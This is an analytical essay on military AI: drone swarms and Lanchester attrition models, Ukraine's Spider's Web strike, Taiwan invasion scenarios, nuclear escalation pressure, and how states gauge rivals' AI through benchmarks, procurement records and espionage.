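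In CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar says the small drones that Ukraine used against Russian bombers in June 2025 cost $600 to $1,000 each. The American military paid $130,000 for each of the 690 Coyote interceptors it bought in fiscal year 2025, according to Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie in CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* A defender may still be right to fire a Coyote at a $1,000 drone that is heading for a bomber worth tens of millions. The bigger problem is that the defender could run out of interceptors. Ukraine launched 117 drones that day, so 690 interceptors would last for about six such attacks even if none missed.

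AI is only one cause of precise mass, since a human pilot with a good camera can already be very accurate. AI mainly removes the need for a trained pilot for every weapon, which matters more as the number of weapons grows. Heitzenrater and colleagues also point out that uncrewed aircraft need no ejection seats or life support, and an air force could store them for years, like missiles. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.

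### Quantity against quality

To show when numbers beat quality, Heitzenrater and colleagues use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. It assumes that everyone on each side can shoot at anyone on the other. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft still flying on the two sides, and let a and b be the number of opponents that one aircraft on each side destroys per hour. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate set by the size and quality of the other:

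dA/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −a·A

It follows that a·A² − b·B² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side whose quality times the square of its numbers is larger wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

In the RAND example, 300 fighters with a 9-to-1 advantage in quality meet 950 simpler aircraft. The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the simpler aircraft score 950² = 902,500. The square root of the difference, 92,500, gives the number of simpler aircraft left when the last fighter is destroyed, which is about 304. The larger force wins but loses about 646 aircraft.

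ScienceBlog's figure of nine opponents killed for every fighter lost holds only when the two sides are equal in number. These fighters start out badly outnumbered, so at first they destroy fewer than three opponents for each loss. At nine to one, they would destroy all 950 opponents and lose only about 106 of their own.

The law also implies that a side with a ninefold disadvantage in quality needs three times the numbers, so at equal spending it wins if its aircraft cost less than a third as much. Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robots would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, and the J-20 side would need a quality advantage of more than 22 to win.

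They doubt that any air force could get so far ahead of a capable rival. Their benchmark is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which they rate as nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. One pair of aircraft from 1945 seems weak evidence for an upper limit, since a modern stealth fighter may be able to shoot before its opponent detects it. The Me 262 also shows what the equations omit, because American pilots often attacked the jets during takeoff or landing, when their speed was no use to them.

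The 950 aircraft win by a small margin, because 900 would produce a draw. Fairly modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Score of the 300 fighters | Score of the 950 simpler aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810,000 | 902,500 | Simpler aircraft win with 304 left |
| Range: only 760 of the simpler aircraft can reach the battle | 810,000 | 577,600 | Fighters win with 161 left |
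| Concentration: the simpler aircraft arrive in two equal waves | 810,000 | 225,625 per wave | Fighters win with 200 left |
| Bases and surprise: a raid destroys 100 fighters on the ground | 360,000 | 902,500 | Simpler aircraft win with 737 left |
| The battle breaks up into one-on-one duels | 2,700 | 950 | Fighters win with 194 left |

In the last row, strength is quality times numbers, without squaring the numbers. The model also leaves out how many missiles each aircraft carries, who can replace losses, and whether either government would keep fighting. It is better for showing why numbers matter than for predicting who would win. It also shows why maintenance matters. When numbers are squared, raising the share of aircraft ready to fly from 60 to 75 percent would raise a force's strength by 56 percent.

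### Whether AI would help Taiwan or China

An army invading Taiwan would have to cross a strait that is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A ship travelling at 28 kilometres an hour needs more than four hours to cross, and many ships would have to make the trip repeatedly. Loaded ships on open water are large, slow and hard to hide. Taiwan would have less trouble finding them than keeping enough weapons through China's opening bombardment and getting those weapons past jamming and air defences.

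Suppose, using invented numbers, that China sends 200 ships and Taiwan can stop the invasion by disabling half of them. Disabling a ship takes three hits, and Taiwan spreads its hits evenly. Taiwan starts with 3,000 drones that can reach the fleet. Under jamming, 5 percent of piloted drones hit a ship, compared with 20 percent of drones with onboard guidance.

| Drones that survive the opening strikes | Ships disabled by piloted drones | Ships disabled by drones with onboard guidance |
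|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 100 |
| 900 | 15 | 60 |

Onboard guidance turns a defence that would fail into one that works even after Taiwan loses half its drones. But if China can use AI to find and destroy 70 percent of them before the fleet sails, the invasion still succeeds. AI therefore seems likely to help the defender most during the crossing and the attacker most in the days before it. Taiwan could improve its chances by dispersing its drones, sheltering them and adding decoys. RAND's *Passive Defenses in Major War* (2025) recommends passive defences like these to deter major powers.

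Precise mass also helps China, whose companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. Ukraine can bring in replacements by road and rail, while Taiwan might have to fight with the drones it had already stored. The small drones used by both armies in Ukraine can usually fly at most a few tens of kilometres, so off Taiwan they could hit ships only near the beaches. Drones that could reach the middle of the strait would be bigger and more expensive. American aircraft would have to fly from bases hundreds of kilometres away, which is the range problem in the Lanchester table.

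China's military gains from AI depend on connecting its systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, identify integration as the key to the Chinese military's goal of "intelligentization". Finding a hidden launcher on Taiwan is useful only if its location reaches a missile crew in time, and outsiders know little about how well Chinese units can relay such information.

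On balance, AI probably makes a quick invasion of Taiwan somewhat harder, if Taiwan's weapons can survive the first days and Chinese leaders know it. Stocks of drones in well-built shelters may deter China more than better software would, because Chinese intelligence can see the shelters. China could also respond by blockading Taiwan instead, and weapons for sinking landing ships would be less useful against a blockade.

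### Battlefield evidence from Ukraine and Iran

In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with AI. Both have since put more of them into service. Dozens of Ukrainian units now use one called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flies it toward the enemy and selects a target on a video screen. A small onboard computer then steers it for the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles and aircraft. In a test that NPR watched, the drone followed a moving car after its pilot let go of the control stick.

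Onboard guidance is a narrow but valuable use of AI, because drones often lose their radio link close to the target. The founder of the company that makes the Lupynis told NPR that AI can make a force 10,000 times more effective. Onboard guidance alone could not do that. If one in five piloted drones hits its target, even perfect guidance would raise hits per drone only fivefold.

Russia may now be going further with autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. They run on small computers that cost about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight partly to calibrate their guidance. This motive is inferred,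 but it would explain why Russia accepted the disadvantages of attacking by day.

Some weapons have become more effective for reasons other than AI. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) attributes the bombs' improved accuracy to satellite-related upgrades. An observer who saw only that the bombs had started hitting their targets despite jamming might have credited AI. Ukraine's long-range campaign has grown largely because Ukraine has more weapons to fire. The think tank CEPA cites an estimate that Ukraine launched more than 2,000 missiles and drones at Russia in April 2026.

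The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides much less evidence about AI. Scharre (2026) calls it America's first experience of a new era, in which affordable drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". But the American tankers and early-warning aircraft that CEPA lists among the losses were parked in the open, so their loss is better evidence about cheap weapons and poor protection than about AI. On the American side, CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Pentagon insisted that it needed models such as Anthropic's Claude without guardrails. The dispute is evidence of how useful the Pentagon expects AI to be, not of how much AI contributed in Iran.

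### Fast defeats and nuclear pressure

A nuclear state that is losing a conventional war may consider using its nuclear weapons, and AI could make it lose faster. Armed forces want AI partly to operate at what Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, called "machine speed". Horowitz describes how this speed might frighten a rival's leaders. If they think their army could collapse before they can make a reasoned decision, they might adopt launch on warning or let lower-ranking commanders order nuclear use. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick intuition than on careful judgement.

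The main reply, also from Horowitz, is that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Scenarios for nuclear use often begin with battlefield losses, so planners have had to think about stress and short deadlines. Pakistan, for example, built its short-range Nasr missile to deter a rapid Indian armoured attack. Even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that loses most of its tanks in a week still has its missile submarines and can threaten to use them if the enemy marches on its capital.

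This is a good reply for a state with a secure second strike, but having a plan does not give leaders more time. Suppose a government expects three weeks between a breakthrough at the front and the loss of its capital, and plans to spend two of them seeking a ceasefire. If the enemy's AI shortens the three weeks to four days, the government reaches the nuclear part of its plan before diplomacy has had much chance to work.

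A conventional attack can also hit nuclear forces, either deliberately or because the same aircraft, radars and communications serve both kinds of war. Horowitz accepts that shared command systems complicate his reply. If an attacker disables a communications centre to stop conventional missile strikes, and the centre also carries nuclear launch orders, the victim can't easily tell whether this was the first step of a disarming attack. Its estimate of S, the value of waiting, then falls. AI could make such mistakes more likely if software ranks targets by their conventional value and nobody has specified which ones to avoid.

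### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces with conventional drones, in an operation called Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, had spent more than 18 months preparing. According to Bondar, agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of what they were carrying, parked the trucks near the bases. Operators then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and flew the drones out using Russian mobile phone networks. The drones struck four bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds that an attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

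The SSU claimed it hit 41 aircraft and damaged most of them beyond repair, but Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports about half that number of aircraft hit.

| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SSU | 41 | Most of the 41 |
| Ukrainian government sources, cited by Dahlgren and MacKenzie | 41 | At least 13 |
| American officials, cited by Reuters | Up to 20 | About 10 |
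| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |

Janes's count is probably the most reliable, because its analysts matched videos of the attack to aircraft in satellite images. The estimates of aircraft destroyed are fairly close, apart from the SSU's larger claim.

AI seems to have played a minor part. The SSU said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. But the drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can follow a stored route without machine learning, so some of what the SSU called AI may have been ordinary automation. Bondar thinks image-recognition software, trained on Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, probably helped pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. She found no public confirmation that any drone completed an attack by itself, and Federico Borsari of CEPA found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach. Dahlgren and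 MacKenzie write that drones located and struck targets independently, a stronger claim than the other accounts support.

If Ukraine did use AI, it was probably of a simple kind. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes algorithms trained on narrow sets of images, not large language models. The SSU gives much of the credit to its agents and its best drone operators. The operation needed trucks to get such small drones to Siberia, but a pilot watching the video could have seen a large bomber on an airfield without image recognition. At Bondar's prices, the drones cost roughly $70,000 to $117,000, excluding the year and a half of secret work inside Russia.

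The attack did little damage to Russia's ability to launch a second strike. Dahlgren and MacKenzie count about 65 bombers in Russia's nuclear force, carrying 586 of its estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. By Janes's count, Ukraine destroyed seven of those bombers. If each carried an equal share, the seven accounted for about 2 percent of Russia's strategic warheads, and Russia could load some of those onto other aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* argues that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war, and that it relies on its submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate. The loss mattered more to Russia's conventional war, because it was using the same bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine.

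Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked anyway. It evidently thought r, the chance of nuclear punishment in the inequality, was very low. Its S was also low, because holding back would have left the bombers free to continue their attacks. The SSU has also reported destroying a bomber at the Engels airfield with drones that flew about 800 kilometres.

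Russia did not respond to Spider's Web with nuclear weapons. Its doctrine allows nuclear use after attacks on critical military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt a nuclear response. Dahlgren and MacKenzie think Spider's Web met that condition, but this seems doubtful because much of Russia's nuclear arsenal survived. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concludes that analysts exaggerate the danger of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes more narrowly that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war, because Russian doctrine is aimed at the United States.

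The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Russia has reacted more strongly when it believed Western countries were involved. After Ukraine fired Western missiles at targets in Russia in November 2024, Moscow attacked Ukraine with a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Massa himself allows that a state might use nuclear weapons if it faced losing a large part of its arsenal. Destroying even one missile submarine in port would be much more serious than destroying a few bombers, according to Missile Matters.

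Spider's Web also provides little evidence about Horowitz's worry over speed, because Russia's army was not collapsing, its leaders could still communicate with their nuclear forces, and they had days to decide what to do. A country with a few dozen warheads might react very differently if cheap drones hit its only bomber base while it was losing a war on the ground. Stronger hangars and better defences against drones, which Bondar recommends, would give that country's leaders less reason to hurry.

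## What one state can learn about another's military AI

Analysts of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web had videos of the drones and satellite images of the burnt bombers, but they could not tell whether AI had guided any drone onto its target. A government that wants to deter a rival has to judge the rival's AI before any battle, usually with much less evidence.

### Why missiles are easier to count

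An intercontinental missile is longer than a bus, and a silo for one takes months to dig. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 100 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. The images set an upper limit on the number of missiles there, and anyone could check the count, but they did not show which silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. Treaties such as New START, between the United States and Russia, reduced this kind of doubt by letting each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

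A trained AI model is a computer file, so an army can copy it to a thousand drones overnight without changing how they look. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". It adds that even tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two rivals could both go to war expecting to win.

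Counting AI systems would also be less informative than counting missiles. Twenty missiles of a known type can destroy about twice as many targets as ten, but adding copies of a poor target-recognition model doesn't make it more accurate, because every copy makes the same mistakes.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays for RAND and Perry World House on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a few specialised facilities that inspectors can watch. Civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same equipment, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to see both a state's military secrets and its companies' commercial ones.

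### The evidence available to outsiders

| Evidence | What it shows about sophistication | What it shows about employment | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A rough limit on the models a state can train and run | Very little | Better methods get more from the same chips, and much of the computing may be commercial |
| Tests of public models | Performance on particular tasks | Nothing directly | The army may use an older, modified or unreleased model |
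| Procurement notices | Which abilities the army thinks it lacks | The intended task, and sometimes the user | Projects fail, and secret contracts are missing |
| Doctrine and research papers | Methods that researchers are trying | The role and authority that leaders want AI to have | Authors describe hopes, and some exaggerate |
| Exercises and parades | Performance in rehearsed conditions | Which units have a system and how they train with it | Organisers can script the result |
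| Battlefield use | Performance against a real enemy | What troops actually do with it | A skilled pilot or a better radar can look like AI |
| Espionage | Possibly the code and the test results | Orders, rules and training | Reports are incomplete, soon out of date and sometimes planted |

Chips and data centres are the parts of military AI that another state can observe most nearly as it observes missile silos, because they are physical and hard to move. Suppose analysts estimate from a data centre's cooling equipment that it uses 150 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the centre can run about 100,000 chips. But newer chips might do three times as much work for the same power, half of the machines might be running online shops, and a more efficient laboratory might need half the usual computing to train a model. Together, these unknowns leave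 a twelvefold range in estimates of how much AI training the centre can support, and analysts would still need other evidence of how the army uses the trained models.

Espionage could reveal more about another state's military AI than any other source. Miles Brundage judges in an essay that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. A government with a stolen model could test it as often as it liked, but it would need a different spy, probably one inside the armed forces, to learn whether officers use the model and what they let it decide.

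China has not fought a large war since 1979, so nobody has seen its forces use AI in a major battle. The closest evidence comes from crime, and it is weak. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show that such a model can help with a real attack. But anyone can download the tool, so they do not show that the Chinese military was responsible or that its cyber units work this way.

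A military parade lets other states see a country's hardware. Beijing's parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. An observer could measure the aircraft from photographs, but couldn't tell how well they would fly without a radio link.

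### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and many Americans had assumed this would keep Chinese laboratories well behind. A week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

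Part of the shock came from a reported cost of about $5.6 million, which many people took to be the whole cost of catching up. DeepSeek had published the figure for V3, the model it built R1 on. It explained in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and left out earlier research and experiments. As a result, many observers who had underestimated what a laboratory could do with limited chips then underestimated how much DeepSeek had spent.

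The episode shows that chips limit capability only loosely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that Chinese laboratories have kept working close to the frontier despite severe shortages of computing power. Most publish their models openly, and other developers then improve on those models. More than 100,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Chips still matter, however. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind the best American ones.

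The release of DeepSeek's R1 model provided no evidence about the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Two months later, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the PLA had started using DeepSeek's models. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) summarises the report, which said the PLA was using the models behind the front lines and was still exploring combat uses.

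### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, including some that no outsider could have trained on, V4 matched a model released eight months earlier. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

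The averages do not show how much the results differed between tasks. V4 scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent, Opus 60 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. CAISI also rated every model on a single scale, on which a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

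Cyberattack has the most obvious military use, and estimates in that field have changed quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, examined a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

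By November, the two House committees had concluded that the supposed six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They relied partly on an American developer's report that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In December the British institute reported that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks.

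Other estimates of China's lag range from below CAISI's to above it. A 2026 CNAS report puts it at 3 to 12 months, according to a translation on the Chinese site Huxiu, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models could extend the lag to 9 months.

| Estimate | What it compared | Result |
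|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months behind |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 on tests in five fields | About 8 months behind |
| CNAS, 2026 | Leading Chinese models in general | 3 to 12 months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on cyberattack tests | 32.2 percent, against an American average of 76.2 percent |
| American developer cited by the House committees, September 2026 | Zhipu's newest model on building cyberattacks | Level with an American model from five months earlier |
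| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks | Level with Claude Mythos 5 |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a country can be eight months behind on average and much closer in one field. The two Kimi results come from different tests, so they do not show how much Moonshot improved between July and December. The House committees also overstate their case a little, since a five-month lag is hardly different from the six months they reject. Their point about access is stronger, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while Zhipu let anyone download its model. An ordinary attacker may therefore have got this ability from China first.

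### Public and unreleased models

All these tests used publicly released models. Laboratories finish models before they release them, and the delay may differ between countries. Suppose the best public Chinese model is eight months behind the best public American one, and American laboratories typically hold their models for three months before release. If Chinese laboratories hold theirs for one month, the true gap is 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 months. If they hold theirs for six months, the gap is 5 months. American officials may know how long their own companies wait, but they have to guess how long Chinese companies do.

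Even invited outsiders struggle to assess unreleased models. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Wu (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove material before publication, and METR thought it had removed most of the evidence that was most important to METR's conclusions, including estimates of progress in algorithms and forecasts of future models. A rival government would normally get less information than METR did, unless it had a spy in the company.

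Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's own tests that public models are also becoming harder to judge (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). When every leading model solves nearly every problem in a test, the test can no longer show which is best.

The United States has had an unusually good view of Chinese AI because Chinese companies publish their models, but that may not last. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If it did, American testers would be examining older Chinese models, and an apparent slowdown in China's progress could simply reflect the restrictions.

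### What Chinese military procurement reveals

The most detailed public evidence on how the PLA wants to use AI comes from its requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024.

The PLA asked for software to find American ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors and choose targets. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and software that could predict the course of political events from news, social media and other public data. The PLA doubts its officers' judgement and hopes that machines can compensate, so its requests for decision-support software may reflect a weakness as well as an ambition.

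Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues read this as experimentation. They stress that the requests do not show whether a supplier produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA adopted it. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

Contract awards are one step closer to a fielded system. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 awards that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Between May and December 2024, the PLA published about a fifth more award notices than in the same months of 2023. State-owned firms and military research institutes still led, but companies with no declared state ownership won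 764 contracts.

Dividing the awards by the requests does not give a success rate, because one project can produce several notices and many contracts are secret. An award also doesn't show that the work was good. If 60 percent of requests lead to a contract, half of the contracts produce a working prototype, and a third of the prototypes enter service, a hundred requests yield 10 systems. With rates of 80, 70 and 60 percent, they yield about 34. The public record is consistent with both. Some bids are also dishonest. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned a 266-person company for a year for falsifying its bidding documents, and calls the offence common.

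The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 requesting DeepSeek-based tools. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later examples from the House investigation. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek and "intelligent attack" for a cyber range, a network for practising computer attack and defence. The committees identified no real operation in which the PLA had used the model. They had "moderate confidence" that people connected to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had a channel to Zhipu, because such people had visited its headquarters several times. They did not report what the visitors discussed.

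CSET's researchers describe this evidence inconsistently. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting AI. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which also rests on procurement documents, says that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. A request to install a model shows that someone wants it and has a budget, which is stronger evidence of adoption than a speech about doctrine but weaker than evidence that a unit trains with the model.

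The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, is of limited help in judging China's military AI. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it states that Chinese companies and universities made progress in 2024 that "narrowed the performance gap" with leading American models. This is consistent with the eight-month gap reported by CAISI, since the gap could have been wider before. But the passage concerns civilian models, and its evidence was already a year old when the report was published.

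Of these sources, the CNAS report comes closest to linking what Chinese models can do to how the PLA uses them. According to Huxiu, CNAS judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the PLA from deploying them widely. None of the sources shows how a Chinese military AI system performs under jamming or deception, the aspect of sophistication that matters most in a war.

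### How American AI looks from China

Chinese observers have similar difficulties. They can use most American public models, and some PLA researchers evidently do. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military and security-linked researchers trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, presumably because they thought those outputs were better than what they could get in China. The practice also makes Chinese systems harder for Americans to assess, because a system trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar tests but worse on problems the original model never addressed.

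Many of the PLA's requests are for ways to find American ships or counter American satellites, which suggests that Chinese planners think the United States is ahead at sea and in space. They may be responding to its navy and satellites more than to its AI.

Chinese commentary can be sceptical about American motives. The editors who introduced the translated CNAS report told readers that it was American conjecture, not objective fact. In their view, hawks in Washington use such assessments to argue for suppressing China. This suspicion makes American warnings hard to interpret. A Chinese analyst who reads in a congressional report that China has nearly caught up may conclude that Congress believes it, or only that the committees want money and export controls.

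### Whether to reveal or conceal

A state has to decide how much of its military AI to show a rival. A capability the rival does not know about cannot deter it, but revealing that capability may help the rival prepare a defence.

In the running example, the adversary puts its chance of success, p, at 0.7, which makes attacking worth 32, compared with 10 for waiting. The defender has secret targeting software that lowers the true chance to 0.5. If it keeps the software secret, the adversary attacks, and the defender has the benefit of surprise in a war it might have avoided. If it reveals the software and the adversary believes it, attacking is worth 0 and the adversary waits. But if the adversary then spends a year developing camouflage that raises p to 0.65, attacking is worth 24 and deterrence fails again. Revealing the software deters the adversary only until countermeasures raise p above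 about 0.56.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that a state's choice to conceal or reveal a clandestine capability depends on how unique the capability is and how well the opponent could respond. Such capabilities lose much of their value once an opponent knows about them. A state with several ways of doing the same job loses less by revealing one of them. A state should also be more willing to reveal a capability that the opponent would need years to counter.

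By this reasoning, a state has more reason to reveal some AI capabilities than others. A secret way into a rival's command network is a poor one to reveal, because the rival may be able to close it within days. Software that recognises launchers is somewhat better, although a new kind of camouflage net might defeat it. A stock of ten thousand drones with onboard guidance is worth showing, because knowing about them does not make them much easier to stop. A state can also show results without revealing the method, for instance by hitting moving ships in an exercise without saying how the weapons found them.

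When a state shows its military AI to a rival, the rival still has to believe what it sees. China has promoted some of its military AI openly. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* reports that Communist Party officials presented a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco as an early showcase of how China was catching up. Such a display is easy to stage, and a state with weak AI has as much reason to stage one as a state with strong AI. The PLA's procurement notices may be better evidence because they were not meant as a message to Washington. The PLA probably published them to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry.

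Concealment has another drawback, according to Sarah Kreps, whose essay draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis. States that cannot tell what a rival has tend to assume the worst and build up their own forces. Another of the essayists, Karl Mueller, lists hiding AI facilities as one way to make an attack on them less likely to succeed. He also lists transparency as one way to reassure a rival that might attack, but a state can't easily do both with the same facility.

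Governments also do not control everything their rivals learn. Companies publish test scores to win customers and withhold other results to protect their business. A company's product launch can alarm a foreign ministry, as DeepSeek's did, even if the company's own government did not intend a signal.

### Confidence-building and verification

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as announcing exercises or exchanging information, that make a state's behaviour less surprising without limiting its weapons. They suit AI fairly well because many of them concern how a state uses its weapons, which technical inspection can reveal little about. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies adopted rules for ships operating close together. The rules covered conduct that any captain could see, so neither navy had to count or inspect the other's weapons to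 check compliance. A similar agreement might require uncrewed ships to keep a certain distance or to signal when no person is steering them.

States could also give notice of exercises with armed autonomous weapons, which would show which units have them, or publish how they test military AI, which would show how much reliability they demand. Armed forces resist both measures because a notice can reveal tactics, and an enemy can learn from a test procedure where to look for failures. States give up much less by making the pledges on human control of nuclear weapons, partly because those pledges disclose nothing about software.

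Perry World House is more hopeful than most about such agreements. Commercial companies developed much of the technology, so their testing standards are already partly public and governments could refer to them. Armed forces also adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement would not become obsolete within months. However, governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new. Probasco and colleagues think binding agreements with China on decision-support software are unlikely, but they think talks might still produce minimum technical standards.

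Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. But armies buy commercial AI because it is good and cheap, and a separate military version would cost more. A mark that a rival's inspectors could read might also help the rival's weapons find the system in wartime.

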